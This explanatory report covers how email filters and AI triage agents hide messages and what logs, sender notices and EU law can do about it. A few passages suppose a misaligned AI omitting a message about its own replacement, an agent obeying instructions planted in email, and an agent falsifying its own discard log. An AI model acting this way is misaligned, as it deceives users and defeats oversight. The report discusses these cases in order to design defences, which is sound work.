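# Transparency and user control over what AI triage agents discard

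## How an AI triage agent makes an item disappear

An AI triage agent is software that decides for a user which incoming items to show, rank low, summarise, archive or delete. The items may be emails, social media posts, search results or phone notifications, and the company that runs the filter or assistant is its operator. Spam filters have done a simple version of this for decades. Newer agents also write digests of what arrives, and some act on the mailbox themselves. These agents save users a lot of reading, but users rarely see what the agents set aside. Companies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to make this filtering more visible and easier to control, including logs of discarded items, notice to senders, random checks, outside audits and legal duties in the European Union.

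A discard is any outcome in which the user is unlikely to see an item. A filter can delete an item, reject it on arrival, quarantine it, archive it or leave it out of a summary. It can also demote the item, which means placing it so low or so far away that the user seldom sees it, without removing it. A wanted item is one that the user would have chosen to see had they known of it. Triage agents are hard to check largely because users can't report having wanted a message they never knew existed.

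### Six points at which an email can vanish

Email is the easiest channel to follow because Google documents much of how Gmail sorts messages. For example, a housing cooperative might use a mailing service to notify residents that the water will be off on Thursday.

The notice can fail before it reaches the mailbox. When the mailing service's server tries to deliver it to Gmail, Gmail checks whether that server may send on behalf of the cooperative's domain. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to set up either SPF (a public list of the servers that may send for a domain) or DKIM (a cryptographic signature on the message). Bulk senders, those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, need both, plus DMARC, the domain owner's published policy for mail that fails those checks. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google has been stepping up enforcement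 since November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes*, a list of the replies Gmail gives to other mail servers, includes an error that a small cooperative could easily run into, in which Gmail temporarily limits the mail it accepts from the sender's address because the domain's SPF record has a suspicious entry. Only the sending server receives the error code, and unless a later attempt succeeds, no folder in the resident's mailbox holds a copy of the notice.

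Even if Gmail accepts the notice, Gmail may classify it as spam and move it to a folder that the resident can open but has little reason to check.

Gmail then sorts the message into a tab. According to Google's *Organize your emails into categories*, the default tabs are Primary, for people the user knows and anything that fits nowhere else, Social, Promotions, Updates (automated notices) and Forums (mailing lists and online groups). A circular from a mailing service could plausibly land in Updates or Forums. It stays in the mailbox, but Gmail sends new-mail notifications only for Primary, so the resident gets no alert. Users can drag a message to another tab but cannot create their own categories.

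Some layouts rank mail by importance instead. The idea goes back to Priority Inbox, which Google (2010) presented as an extension of the spam filter to mail that "isn't outright junk but isn't very important". It split the inbox into "Important and unread", "Starred" and "Everything else". Google's *Choose your inbox type* still lists it as an option, along with a simpler split that puts important mail at the top. Google's *Importance markers in Gmail* lists signals behind the ranking, including whom users email and how often, which messages they open, answer, star, archive or delete, and the keywords in mail they usually read. A cooperative that writes twice a year and never gets a reply would probably score low on most of these signals.

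A message that gets through the sorting can still be left out of an AI summary. Gmail uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to condense long threads into a few key points, and began offering this at no charge in January 2026 (Google, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). In November Google (2026) extended Gemini features in Gmail to more customers of Workspace, its suite for organisations. Users must be 18 or older and have Gmail's "smart features" switched on (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*). If the water notice is the fourteenth reply in a thread about the garden, the summary may well cover only the garden. Blake Barnes, who runs product management for Gmail, told Lichtenberg (2026, *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*) that the AI's answers carry exact citations so that users can check the original email. These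 citations let users verify what a summary contains, but don't lead them to a message it omits.

Finally, an agent may move or delete the message on its own. Archived mail disappears from all the tabs, and the user has to look for it under the All mail label. Barnes told Lichtenberg that Google intends to go step by step, from suggestions that the user accepts or rejects, to actions that the user approves, to an optional autopilot for some kinds of email. He called the news stories about agents that accidentally deleted a whole inbox a cautionary tale. Gemini Spark, a personal agent that Google announced in May 2026, is supposed to ask before "high-stakes actions", but Google's examples are sending emails and adding calendar events, not archiving. Each act of archiving looks trivial, which is a reason to expect agents to do it without asking, and any harm builds up over hundreds of such acts.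 Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found unreleased code in the Gmail app that would let Gemini carry out tasks from the inbox and wait for confirmation before sending an email or marking a task as complete. Such code is not always released.

Feeds, search and notifications work in much the same way. A social network removes some posts and ranks the rest. A search engine leaves some pages out of its index, ranks others on page five, and may put an AI answer above all of them. A phone can silence or bundle alerts. The full set of a user's emails can at least be defined, because each was addressed to that user, but no user could list all the posts a feed draws from.

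### Gmail's AI Inbox

AI Inbox adds another filter to the existing ones. It is a separate page in Gmail that shows suggested to-dos, such as a bill with its due date, and "topics to catch up on", which are short summaries of matters that may span several threads. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, a help page from the feature's beta period, it draws only on messages in the Primary tab. It leaves out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it does not support attachments, encrypted emails or delegated inboxes, which one person manages for another.

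A mistake at an earlier stage therefore carries forward. If Gmail files the water notice under Updates, AI Inbox cannot surface it, however urgent the text, because AI Inbox selects only from Primary. The exclusion of snoozed mail is also odd, since people often snooze a message because they mean to come back to it. AI Inbox then makes its own selection from the mail in Primary. In its launch announcement, Google named some of the signals that identify a user's "VIPs": people the user emails frequently, people in the contacts list, and relationships inferred from the content of messages.

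Gmail gives users few controls over AI Inbox. A checkbox in the inbox settings shows or hides it, and next to each item the user can remove a to-do, rate the item or report abuse. Another button marks all the emails in a topic as read, in the ordinary inbox as well. With one click, a user who trusts a short summary can therefore clear the unread marks that would have shown which messages they never opened.

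Google opened AI Inbox to trusted testers in January 2026, then to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan, and in May to the cheaper Plus and Pro plans in the United States. The rollout to paid Workspace accounts began on 12 October for organisations that take new features early and on 26 October for the others, according to Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements. Starter and education editions are to follow. The feature works only in US English, and administrators cannot control it. As of mid-October, personal accounts still needed a paid AI subscription (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*).

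The most detailed account of how well AI Inbox works is one reviewer's experience over a few weeks, in Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026). The reviewer, whose inboxes held more than 100,000 emails, was pleased that AI Inbox caught a warning about unauthorised parking in an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall", which a human skimming subject lines would probably have skipped. On other days the lists looked barren. Sometimes the reviewer and their partner received the same email and AI Inbox highlighted it for only one of them. The reviewer concluded that the feature "probably filters out too much", and asked for a way to specify which emails it should always or never show.

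### Why nobody notices the missing message

The reviewer discovered those omissions by luck, because a second mailbox happened to hold the same message. Most users have no such comparison. They can see an unwanted email that the filter lets through, but when a wanted email doesn't get through, the inbox looks the same as if nobody had sent it.

Suppose a user receives 6,000 messages a month, or 200 a day, and the triage agent shows 1,500 of them and discards 4,500. The user would have wanted 945.

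| | Shown | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 900 | 45 | 945 |
| Not wanted | 600 | 4,455 | 5,055 |
| Total | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |

Recall is the share of all wanted items that the filter shows, here 900 out of 945, or 95.2%. The elusion rate is the share of discarded items that were wanted, here 45 out of 4,500, or 1%. Even with rates this good, the user loses one wanted message in every 21, or three every two days, with no sign that any are missing, while the 600 unwanted messages the filter shows each month are there to see and complain about.

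The elusion rate can be very misleading on its own. If the user had wanted only 90 messages and the agent had discarded 45 of them, the elusion rate would still be 1%, but recall would be 50%. When an agent discards a very large number of messages, a low elusion rate can still mean that it discarded most of what the user cared about, so both numbers are worth asking for.

Feedback can make the imbalance worse. Google tells bulk senders that Gmail's classifications change with users' corrections, such as unmarking spam or moving a message to another category. But users can correct only the mistakes they come across. AI Inbox has rating buttons next to the items it displays, but none for missing items. Opening and answering mail also affect the importance ranking, and people can't do either with mail they haven't seen. A filter that learns from these signals would probably become stricter over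 time, or at least repeat its wrongful discards. This is an inference from the documented signals, and the effect could be small.

The remaining check is the user's own habit of looking through the inbox, and that habit fades. In *Blame My AI Agent*, technology columnist Siegler (2026) describes handing email triage to three assistants (Meta Muse, ChatGPT Dots and Claude Duet). Siegler checked the inbox in parallel at first, but after a few months was content to give up control. Siegler predicts that "my agent didn't flag it" will become a stock excuse for unanswered mail. A sender who hears this at least learns that the message went astray, but one who never asks will probably assume the recipient chose not to reply.

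### Honest error, systematic lean and targeted suppression

Wrongful discards have different causes, and different evidence would reveal each one. An honest error is a wrong discard with no pattern that serves anyone. The usual cause is a weak classifier that misjudges a message because its subject line is vague or its sender's domain is badly configured. The 45 lost messages might all be honest errors, in which case they would be scattered more or less at random across senders and topics.

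Systematic lean is a filter's tendency to discard one kind of sender, topic or view more than another, across many items or users. An operator with commercial interests might favour mail from its advertisers, and one with political interests might demote a party's newsletters. Lean can also arise unintentionally, because signals such as frequent correspondence and the contacts list favour people the user already knows over strangers and small organisations that seldom write. Suppose 90 of the 945 wanted messages come from small local organisations, and 20 of the 45 lost messages are among them. Recall for those senders is then 78%, against 97% for everyone else, but the overall figures are the same as if the losses were spread evenly.

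Targeted suppression is the deliberate discard of a few chosen items or senders. An operator might hide news of a lawsuit against it from its users. An attacker might break into a mailbox and add a rule that archives the bank's fraud alerts, or plant text in an incoming email that an AI agent then treats as an instruction. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims diverge from those of the people it works for, might leave a message about replacing it out of the morning summary. The AI case is the most speculative, but all three would affect recall in the same way. Three suppressed messages on top of the 45 lost by mistake would lower recall from 95.2% to 94.9%, a change too small to notice in an average.

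A user cannot tell from a single missing email which of these has happened. When AI Inbox showed an email to one partner and not the other, an inaccurate classifier was by far the most likely explanation, but the reviewer would have seen the same thing if someone had chosen to hide the email.

### What to ask of any remedy

Four questions help to judge a mechanism meant to expose such discards. Does it reach every discarded item? Does it rely on what the filter reports about its own behavior? How small a pattern can it reveal? How much of the user's attention does it require?

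Whether a user can find a missing item depends on which of the stages above removed it. Gmail's All Mail label holds messages that the user or an agent has archived, but not messages that the server refused. If the server refused the cooperative's notice, the user would never find it there, even by searching every week.

A filter's explanation of its own decisions matters most when somebody has something to hide. When a user hovers over Gmail's importance marker, Gmail shows why it marked the email as important. This helps users catch honest errors, because a silly reason is easy to recognise. But the explanation comes from the same operator that ranked the email, and a dishonest operator or a compromised agent could supply a plausible false reason as easily as a true one.

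In the mailbox with 6,000 messages, the three patterns differ in size and so in how hard they are to detect. Measuring honest error means finding 45 scattered losses, detecting lean means noticing that 20 of them share a type of sender, and catching suppression means picking out three particular messages. A method that estimates the elusion rate very well may have almost no chance of finding those three.

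Reviewing the discards uses up attention that the user wanted to save. At five seconds per subject line, checking all 4,500 takes six and a quarter hours a month, or a little over eight minutes for each wanted message recovered.

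## Spam folders, quarantine digests and discard logs

Most email users can look for discarded mail in their spam folder. In a national survey by the Pew Research Center (2003), internet users already feared that recipients' filters were screening out important emails they had sent. Many workplaces also hold some mail in quarantine and email staff a digest of it. Both tools are useful models for a discard log, a record of every item an AI agent sets aside, partly because their flaws are easy to see.

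### The spam folder

According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, the spam folder holds messages that Gmail identified as spam, messages the user reported, messages caught by controls that an employer's or school's administrator has set, and mail from senders the user has tried to unsubscribe from. A warning at the top of each message explains why it was marked as spam, such as an unconfirmed sender or an address that imitates a familiar one. Gmail deletes spam automatically after 30 days.

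A user who finds a wanted message in the spam folder can click "Not spam". If the user had put the message there themselves, this also keeps the sender's future mail out of the folder. However, Gmail keeps treating mail from blocked senders as spam even after the user rescues a message. When a user reports spam, Google receives a copy and may analyse it, and Gmail gets better at identifying similar emails. But users don't make these reports very carefully. In a 2025 survey by ZeroBounce, a company that helps marketers get their mail into inboxes, 80% of consumers marked emails as spam at first glance. A classifier that learns from those reports partly learns what looks like spam at a glance, which may well include a plainly formatted notice from a housing cooperative.

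The spam folder contains only mail that the server accepted, so in November 2026 many people could not find missing messages there. Heaton (2026) reported in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* that Outlook.com and Hotmail, Microsoft's free email services, refused some of the email that businesses sent over the weekend of 6 to 9 November. The refusals were permanent, so the sending servers did not try again, and nobody told the recipients. DMARKOFF, a testing firm, sent a message to 16 mailboxes on these services from a domain without a DMARC record, and all 16 refused it. After the firm added the most basic record, all 16 accepted the same message.

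Microsoft blamed a faulty update to its spam rules and rolled it back. The mistake was unintentional, but it systematically disadvantaged senders who had not published a DMARC record, including small offices sending one-line replies. Recipients who searched their junk folders every day that weekend would have found no sign of the problem.

Deliberate policy can take mail out of the user's reach in the same way. Microsoft's *Announcements* for people who run mail servers set out authentication rules, starting in May 2025, for domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day. Outlook.com would send mail that broke the rules to the junk folder at first, and would "shortly" start rejecting it. Rejection makes little difference to a spammer, but it means a user can no longer recover a wanted newsletter that breaks the rules.

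Attackers can also hide a message without changing the filter. Google's page describes hackers who flood an inbox with subscriptions and promotional offers so that the victim overlooks a security alert from the bank. A triage agent that discards these emails in bulk could discard the alert too.

### How much wanted mail gets caught, and who looks

Independent tests of spam filters find very few wrongly blocked messages. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested 11 products for the testing organisation Virus Bulletin on a live stream of 99,011 emails over 16 days in May 2026. The stream included 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. Nine products blocked none of the legitimate emails, the open-source filter Rspamd blocked 39 (3.31%), and its premium version blocked two. Zoho Mail, one of the nine, blocked two newsletters.

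A filter that makes no errors on 1,177 emails could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.25%, at 95% confidence. A user who gets 945 wanted messages a month would lose two or three of them at that rate, and 31 at Rspamd's. Virus Bulletin tested half of the products privately and did not publish their results, and a maker who expects to do badly has an obvious reason to prefer a private test. The test also covers only spam filtering. An AI agent that archives legitimate but unimportant mail has to guess what one particular person would want to read, which is much harder and can't be measured with a shared set of test emails.

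Triage tools discard far more than spam. *Unwrap Your Inbox 2025* (2025), a yearly recap from SaneBox, which sells an email filter, reports that only 24% of SaneBox members' messages stayed in the inbox. This is close to the running example, where the agent shows 1,500 of 6,000 messages. SaneBox describes the other 76% as emails that "aren't worth your time", but that figure includes any messages the filter removed by mistake.

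Many people don't check their spam folder often enough to correct filtering mistakes. MediaPost, a marketing trade publication, reported from the ZeroBounce survey that 76% of consumers check the folder. The survey found that 23% check every month, 25% only a few times a year, and 14% never. These figures are rough because the published shares don't account for everyone and the company that ran the survey has an interest in the result. Still, Gmail deletes spam after 30 days, and at least 39% of respondents check less often than that. Someone who checks four times a year can see at most about a third of the messages that passed through the folder.

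Checking also takes time, so even rare errors matter. The 2004 paper *"In vivo" spam filtering* discusses the argument that filtering out even a little legitimate email defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to review the spam folder.

Product tests also give vendors a reason to block suspicious messages outright. SE Labs, a security testing company, gives a service more points for blocking a malicious message completely than for sending it to the junk folder, because it thinks threats should stay as far from the user as possible. It also expects legitimate mail to reach the inbox. The scoring makes sense for real threats, but it rewards the outcome that leaves users least able to notice a mistake.

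### Workplace quarantine

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can hold suspicious mail in quarantine, outside the user's mailbox. By default, Microsoft delivers spam and bulk mail to the Junk Email folder, but its Strict security preset quarantines both, and administrators can choose to do the same.

Users may get a quarantine notification, an email listing the messages the filter has held back. Administrators choose whether it goes out every four hours, daily or weekly. Some default policies turn it off, so a user may get no list at all. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry shows the sender, subject and date, but not why the message was held. To find the reason, the user has to open the quarantine page, which sorts messages into fixed categories such as bulk, spam, malware and phishing.

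What users can do with a quarantined message depends on why it was held. By default they can view, release or delete messages held as bulk, spam or ordinary phishing. Only administrators can see malware, phishing that the filter is highly confident about, and messages held by a mail flow rule, which an administrator writes for the whole organisation. No setting lets users release malware or high-confidence phishing themselves, and at most they can ask an administrator to release it. Microsoft's *How to configure quarantine permissions and policies* recommends requiring users to ask an administrator to release ordinary phishing too.

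Restricting dangerous mail makes sense, since a person fooled by a fake invoice would probably release it. The default for mail flow rules is harder to defend. An employer could write a rule that quarantines everything from a trade union's domain, and by default employees wouldn't see those messages in the digest or on the quarantine page. An attacker with an administrator's password could hide warnings from the bank in the same way. Microsoft audits every action that users and administrators take on quarantined messages, which would help an internal investigation unless the people running it wrote the rule.

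Even for messages that users may see, the page works best for someone who already knows what is missing. Microsoft lets users search by the sender's address or the subject, but they must type the entire subject, without wildcards. The search box covers only the messages in the current view. To search by subject, a resident who suspects that the cooperative has written about the water would need the exact subject line of an email they have never seen. Once a message passes its expiry date, which administrators control, nobody can recover it.

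### A discard log for an AI agent

Many people who already work with AI agents want records of this kind. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 62 (57.9%) wanted persistent information or audit logs. The researchers recruited respondents through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social networks, and they acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions about permissions. The questions concerned coding agents, and 58.9% of the same group said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information. The survey is therefore decent evidence that programmers want logs, but weak evidence about people who want an agent to deal with their email.

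Microsoft's quarantine page already has most of the columns that a triage agent's log would need, including the time, sender, subject, reason, expiry date and the person who released the message.

| Field | What it records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID | The identifier in the email's header | Matching the log against other records |
| Times | When the message arrived, when the agent discarded it, when it expires | Finding everything from one bad weekend |
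| Sender and subject | Both, in full | Recognising a wanted message |
| Outcome | Rejected, deleted, quarantined, archived, demoted or left out of a summary | Knowing whether a copy still exists |
| Decider | The filter, rule or agent responsible, with its version | Telling an agent's mistake from a spam filter's |
| Reason code | One entry from a fixed list | Sorting and counting |
| Model's comment | The agent's own explanation, labelled as such | A quick read, to be treated with caution |
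| Later events | Restored, removed or purged, and by whom | Keeping the record complete |

Operators should keep the discard log longer than the messages themselves. Thirty days is too short because a user may not notice that a yearly insurance renewal is missing until the policy lapses. At 500 bytes each, 4,500 entries a month take up a little over 2 megabytes, so an operator could easily keep them for more than a year. Keeping the log reduces privacy, because it preserves the senders and subjects of messages that the user may have wanted gone. Users should be able to purge entries, with the log keeping only a note that they did so.

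Search has to match fragments, so that typing "water" finds the notice. It should also group entries by sender. A user who would never read 4,500 lines might glance at a list of senders with counts, and would notice if the agent had discarded every message from the children's school. This grouping is the log's best tool against systematic bias, although users still have to recognise the senders that matter to them.

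Users can undo a discard only if a copy of the message still exists. Brown University's *Decide Whether to Delete or Archive in Google Mail* (Obodda, 2026) explains that deleted mail is permanently lost after 30 days in the trash, while archived mail stays searchable. An agent should therefore have permission to archive but not to delete. The undo button should put the message at the top of the inbox, because an email restored to its original place three weeks down the list is still effectively hidden. Users should decide separately whether to change how the agent treats the sender. Because the log records which version of a filter made each decision, users could also reverse all of a faulty update's decisions at once.

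### The reconciliation check

A complete log allows a simple piece of bookkeeping. Every message received should appear either among those shown or in the log:

received = shown + logged

In the running example, the 1,500 messages shown and the 4,500 logged add up to the 6,000 received. If the agent hides three more messages and shows only 1,497, whether the totals still match depends on how it hides them.

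| What happened to the three messages | Received | Shown | Logged | Does it balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent archived them and logged them with a false reason | 6,000 | 1,497 | 4,503 | Yes |
| The agent deleted them and logged nothing | 6,000 | 1,497 | 4,500 | No, three are missing |
| The agent deleted them and logged three other discards twice | 6,000 | 1,497 | 4,503 | In total yes, but the message IDs don't match |
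| The server refused them on arrival | 5,997 | 1,497 | 4,500 | Yes |

Comparing message IDs is better than comparing totals because it also exposes duplicate entries and identifies the missing messages. In a mailbox of 6,000 messages, three lost messages barely change recall, but comparing IDs reveals them as clearly as it would in a mailbox of 60.

A balanced log doesn't show whether the discards were right. All 45 of the honest errors could be properly recorded in it, and the totals would still agree. To find them, someone has to check the entries, or at least a random sample.

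The check also has to allow for ordinary changes. Some messages arrive just before midnight and are sorted just after, users delete messages themselves, and security software removes others later. Microsoft reports that its Defender product removes on average 70.8% of malicious email after delivery. Without an entry for each removal, a count at the end of the month would come up short. If the totals are off by a few every month for innocent reasons, users will ignore the month when three messages are deliberately made to disappear.

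### Where logs break

The agent writes its own log, which is an obvious weakness. An agent that wants to hide a message, or that has followed a malicious instruction in an email, can leave out the entry. If it also supplies the count of messages received, it can make the totals balance. Many programmers have similar doubts about coding agents. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking.

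The remedy is to keep the log on the mail server. An agent archives, moves or deletes messages through the server, so the server can record each action. It can also record moves made by mailbox rules that an attacker may have added. The agent could read this log but not edit it. Mail services already keep similar records. In a test of security products that run on top of Microsoft 365, Virus Bulletin (2026) used the service's own labels, such as "FilteredAsSpam" and "Quarantined", to work out what Microsoft had caught without the add-ons.

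Logging at the server works well when one company runs the mailbox and another supplies the agent, but Google does both in Gmail. A Gmail server log could still expose an agent that is making mistakes or has been hijacked. A user who suspects Google itself would need a message count from another source, such as a second provider that receives a copy of every message.

The server should also log its refusals. It usually has the sender's address when it refuses a message, though it may never store the contents. Most refused messages would be real spam, so a daily total with the most frequent domains would be more practical than a full list. During Microsoft's faulty update, these totals might have shown a jump over the weekend, and a recipient could have asked the senders to try again.

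The reason field needs separate treatment because the server can't guarantee that the reason is accurate. If a language model writes "duplicate of an earlier newsletter", the explanation is plausible but may not describe what caused the decision. Text planted in an email could even dictate the reason. The server can still record relevant facts, such as which user rule applied and which version of the agent was running. The log should also include evidence that lets users check the reason where possible, such as the ID of the original when the model calls a message a duplicate.

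Omissions from a summary are harder to track, because the omitted message isn't moved. The water notice stays in the inbox, the server has no request to record, and the reconciliation check counts the notice as shown. If the user reads only the summary, that count is wrong. Suppose a page like Gmail's AI Inbox draws on all 1,500 messages shown and mentions 300 of them. For a user who reads only that page, the other 1,200 are also discards, which brings the total to 5,700.

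A coverage list would fix part of this. For each summary, the server would record which messages the agent opened, and the agent would have to link every statement to its source. The messages it opened but did not cite are the omissions, and they can go into the log like any other discard. In the garden thread, the list might show that the agent read 14 messages, cited five and left out nine, including the fourteenth. Google's help page for AI Inbox describes links from each item to the related email but no list of what AI Inbox omits. Messages the agent never opened would need entries too, since AI Inbox skips everything outside the Primary tab.

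Even a coverage list tracks only whole messages. If the cooperative mentions the water in the last line of an email about garden fees, a summary can cite the email for the fees and omit the water, and the email will still be listed as covered. To catch the omission, the agent would have to mark the sentences it used and the user would have to read the rest, which may save little effort over reading the whole email.

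## Silent discard or notice to the sender

The sender of a discarded message also has a record of it. The housing cooperative keeps a copy of its water notice and knows when it went out. If Gmail refused the notice on arrival, the cooperative may be the only party outside the mail companies that knows it existed. If the cooperative learns that delivery failed, it can phone residents or post a paper notice in the stairwell. Whether it learns this depends on when the filter acts and what the filter sends back.

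### Refusal, bounce and silence

Mail servers exchange messages using the SMTP protocol, and *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) defines the current version. The sending server connects, gives a return address, names each recipient and then transmits the text. The receiving server answers at every step and can refuse at any of them, usually with error code 550 for policy reasons. It becomes responsible for the message only when it answers "250 OK" to the complete text. If it refuses, the sending server is still responsible for the message and reports the failure to its own user. The receiving server emails nobody, and if the sending server belongs to a spammer, nothing further happens.

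*Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) recommends that receiving servers add detailed status codes, which let the sender's software show the exact reason in the sender's own language. Somebody still has to read the codes, and a volunteer at the cooperative would probably see them only by opening the mailing service's delivery report.

Refusal suits spam filters better than AI agents. The receiving server should answer as fast as it can once the text has arrived, because a slow answer can make the sending server transmit the message again, so a language model has little time to read it. The server also gives one answer to the text for all recipients together. In an example from RFC 5321, a message is addressed to Jones, Green and Brown. The server rejects Green's address, which has no mailbox there, before the text arrives, then sends a single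 "250 OK" accepting the text for both Jones and Brown. If Jones's agent found the text uninteresting and Brown's did not, the server could not refuse it for Jones alone. Personal triage therefore mostly happens after the server has accepted the message.

If a server accepts a message and then can't deliver it, it must email a failure notice, or bounce, to the return address. But anyone can forge a return address. If a spammer puts a schoolteacher's address on a million messages and 2% of them bounce, the teacher receives 20,000 failure notices for mail someone else sent. Klensin therefore advises against bouncing hostile mail unless the receiving site is confident that the notice will be "usefully delivered". Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, likewise advises its members to refuse unwanted mail without generating bounces and, where they can't, to suppress notices for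 some classes of message.

The third option is to accept the message and delete it without notifying the sender. Klensin writes that dropping mail silently is "permitted in practice" but "extremely dangerous", and that operators should consider it only when they are very confident that the messages are "seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate". An agent that deletes a newsletter because the user seldom opens it falls far short of that standard.

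The two pieces of advice conflict. In the month RFC 5321 appeared, Jeroen van Aart asked on a mailing list for users of the mail server Exim how anyone could sanely determine that a bounce would be useful. In the same message, quoted in Sherman's *RFC 5321, 5322* (2008), van Aart pointed out that servers would end up withholding legitimate bounces too. SPF has since made the question easier to answer, because it checks the domain in the return address, where a bounce would go.

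The standard is under revision, and the text on this point has been contentious. A draft by Klensin (2025), *SMTP*, required a server to preserve an accepted message until the next system takes over or until somebody has "deliberately discarded" it. Dave Crocker, a participant in the discussion, objected that this was too strict and proposed that a server's responsibility could include "judiciously deciding" to discard. Both versions allow deliberate discards. Klensin's draft also kept the warning about silent dropping. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes these standards, and its steering group, the IESG, has approved a later draft, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action*. The IETF had not published that draft as of August 2026.

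| What the filter does | Does the sender hear of it? | Can the recipient find a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses during transfer | Yes, from the sender's own server | No |
| Accepts, then bounces | Yes, if the return address is genuine | Usually not |
| Accepts, then deletes silently | No | No |
| Moves to spam or quarantine | No | Sometimes, until it expires |
| Archives, demotes or omits from a summary | No | Yes, by searching |

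Silent deletion is the worst case because neither the sender nor the recipient knows that a message was lost. Schulzrinne (2008), in *Last Call*, described an accidental version in which web servers that were not meant to receive mail accepted it anyway and stored it in a file that no one saw. The sender "never suspects that anything is amiss".

Most of an AI agent's discards leave the sender with misleading records. If Gmail files the water notice under Updates and AI Inbox never mentions it, the cooperative's report still lists it as delivered, because the server returned "250 OK". Senders can ask a server to confirm delivery, but Klensin and Murchison note that few systems support such requests, and a confirmation would show only that the message reached the mailbox.

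### How senders lost their recourse

A sender who learns of a discard also needs somewhere to complain. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace how this changed for email. As commercial mail grew in the 1990s, volunteers began compiling public blocklists of network addresses known for abuse. The best known are Spamhaus and SpamCop. Any mail server could subscribe to a list. The criteria for listing were fairly transparent, and listed senders could follow a procedure to be removed. People argued about the lists in technical forums and sometimes in court.

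Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, including every innocent sender in a region or at a provider, which critics called "digital redlining". From the mid-2000s the lists also struggled with the volume of spam, as criminals began to send it from large networks of hijacked home computers. Providers moved to machine-learning classifiers trained on mail from many customers, which scaled better and improved further as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo grew. But the classifiers are proprietary, and senders get no reason for a decision. The industry now coordinates its practices in M3AAWG, a working group against messaging abuse that restricts membership and does not publish its proceedings.

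Gamba and colleagues conclude that inbox quality improved substantially while the organised ability to challenge spam filtering collapsed. The first claim is easy to believe, and the second fits the history they tell. Their evidence is a comparison of four technologies drawn from earlier research, and they acknowledge that it does not settle whether better filtering required the loss of recourse. Senders also get somewhat more information than this account suggests. A cooperative whose mail Gmail refuses over a faulty SPF record can look up the error code and fix the record. Senders get the least notice when a classifier moves a message to spam or another tab because of its content.

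Personal AI agents could make recourse harder still. A sender on a blocklist had only one listing to appeal. If 300 residents each have an agent that filters messages by different criteria, the cooperative has 300 decisions to contest. Only the resident can overrule each agent, and the resident doesn't know a message was discarded. A notice to the sender would let the cooperative contact that resident another way.

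### The EU duty to give reasons

Social networks owe their users more than mail providers do, at least in the EU. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 covers every hosting service, meaning a service that stores information for its users. When a provider removes a post or restricts its visibility because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the poster a statement of reasons. According to the explanatory recitals in the Council of the EU's text, the statement should set out the decision, the reasons and the ways to contest it, even when software made the decision alone. Restrictions include demotion in a ranking and shadow banning, which limits a user's reach without the user's knowledge.

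The provider must give the statement by the date the restriction takes effect, according to *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a copy of the Act published by the compliance firm Prighter. The duty applies only if the provider knows the user's electronic contact details, and it does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content. The recitals connect this exception with bots, fake accounts and other manipulation, so it covers spammers but not ordinary shops.

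A much larger gap concerns the grounds for demotion. If a platform demotes the cooperative's post because it mistook the post for a scam, the cooperative should get a statement. If the post sinks because a ranking model predicts that few people will care about it, the platform has found nothing illegal and no breach of its terms, and Article 17 seems to require nothing. Most of a triage agent's decisions are of this second kind. An operator that wanted to bury a story about itself could also lower the story's predicted interest and give no reasons. The story's author could go to court, as a Dutch user of X has done over a hidden demotion, but only after noticing that the story had been demoted.

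Statements of reasons can also show patterns. *The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained* (Husovec, 2023) lists a database of all the statements among the Act's transparency measures. No single poster can tell whether a platform restricts one kind of speaker more than another, but a researcher with many statements can at least count restrictions by reason and type of content. The count relies on platforms' own reports and doesn't cover ordinary ranking.

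It is unsettled whether Article 17 applies to email. The recitals expressly exclude email from the category of online platforms because the sender decides who receives it. But Article 17 applies to all hosting services, including those that are not platforms. Husovec classifies the storage of webmail, as in Gmail or Hotmail, as hosting, and the sending of email as infrastructure, which Article 17 does not cover. On that reading, the duty does not apply when a provider refuses a message during transfer, but it might apply when the provider removes a stored message.

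Other texts suggest that the duty to give a statement of reasons does not apply. The recitals list interpersonal communication services among the examples of "mere conduit", the legal term for services that only transmit, but leave the classification of each service to a case-by-case assessment. The Irish regulator, in Coimisiún na Meán's *Who does the DSA apply to?*, puts direct messaging in the same category. Even if a mailbox counts as hosting, the provider arguably stores the message for the mailbox owner, while Article 17 protects the person who supplied the information to the service. A sender with an account elsewhere might still qualify, since the Irish regulator counts anyone who engages with a service as a recipient of it. Ordinary spam filtering probably does not require a statement of reasons, but this will remain uncertain until a court or regulator decides.

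Mail providers above a size threshold have one clear duty, which is to publish a yearly report on their content moderation. Husovec expects this report to include how they filter spam, but the cooperative could not use it to find out what happened to its own notice.

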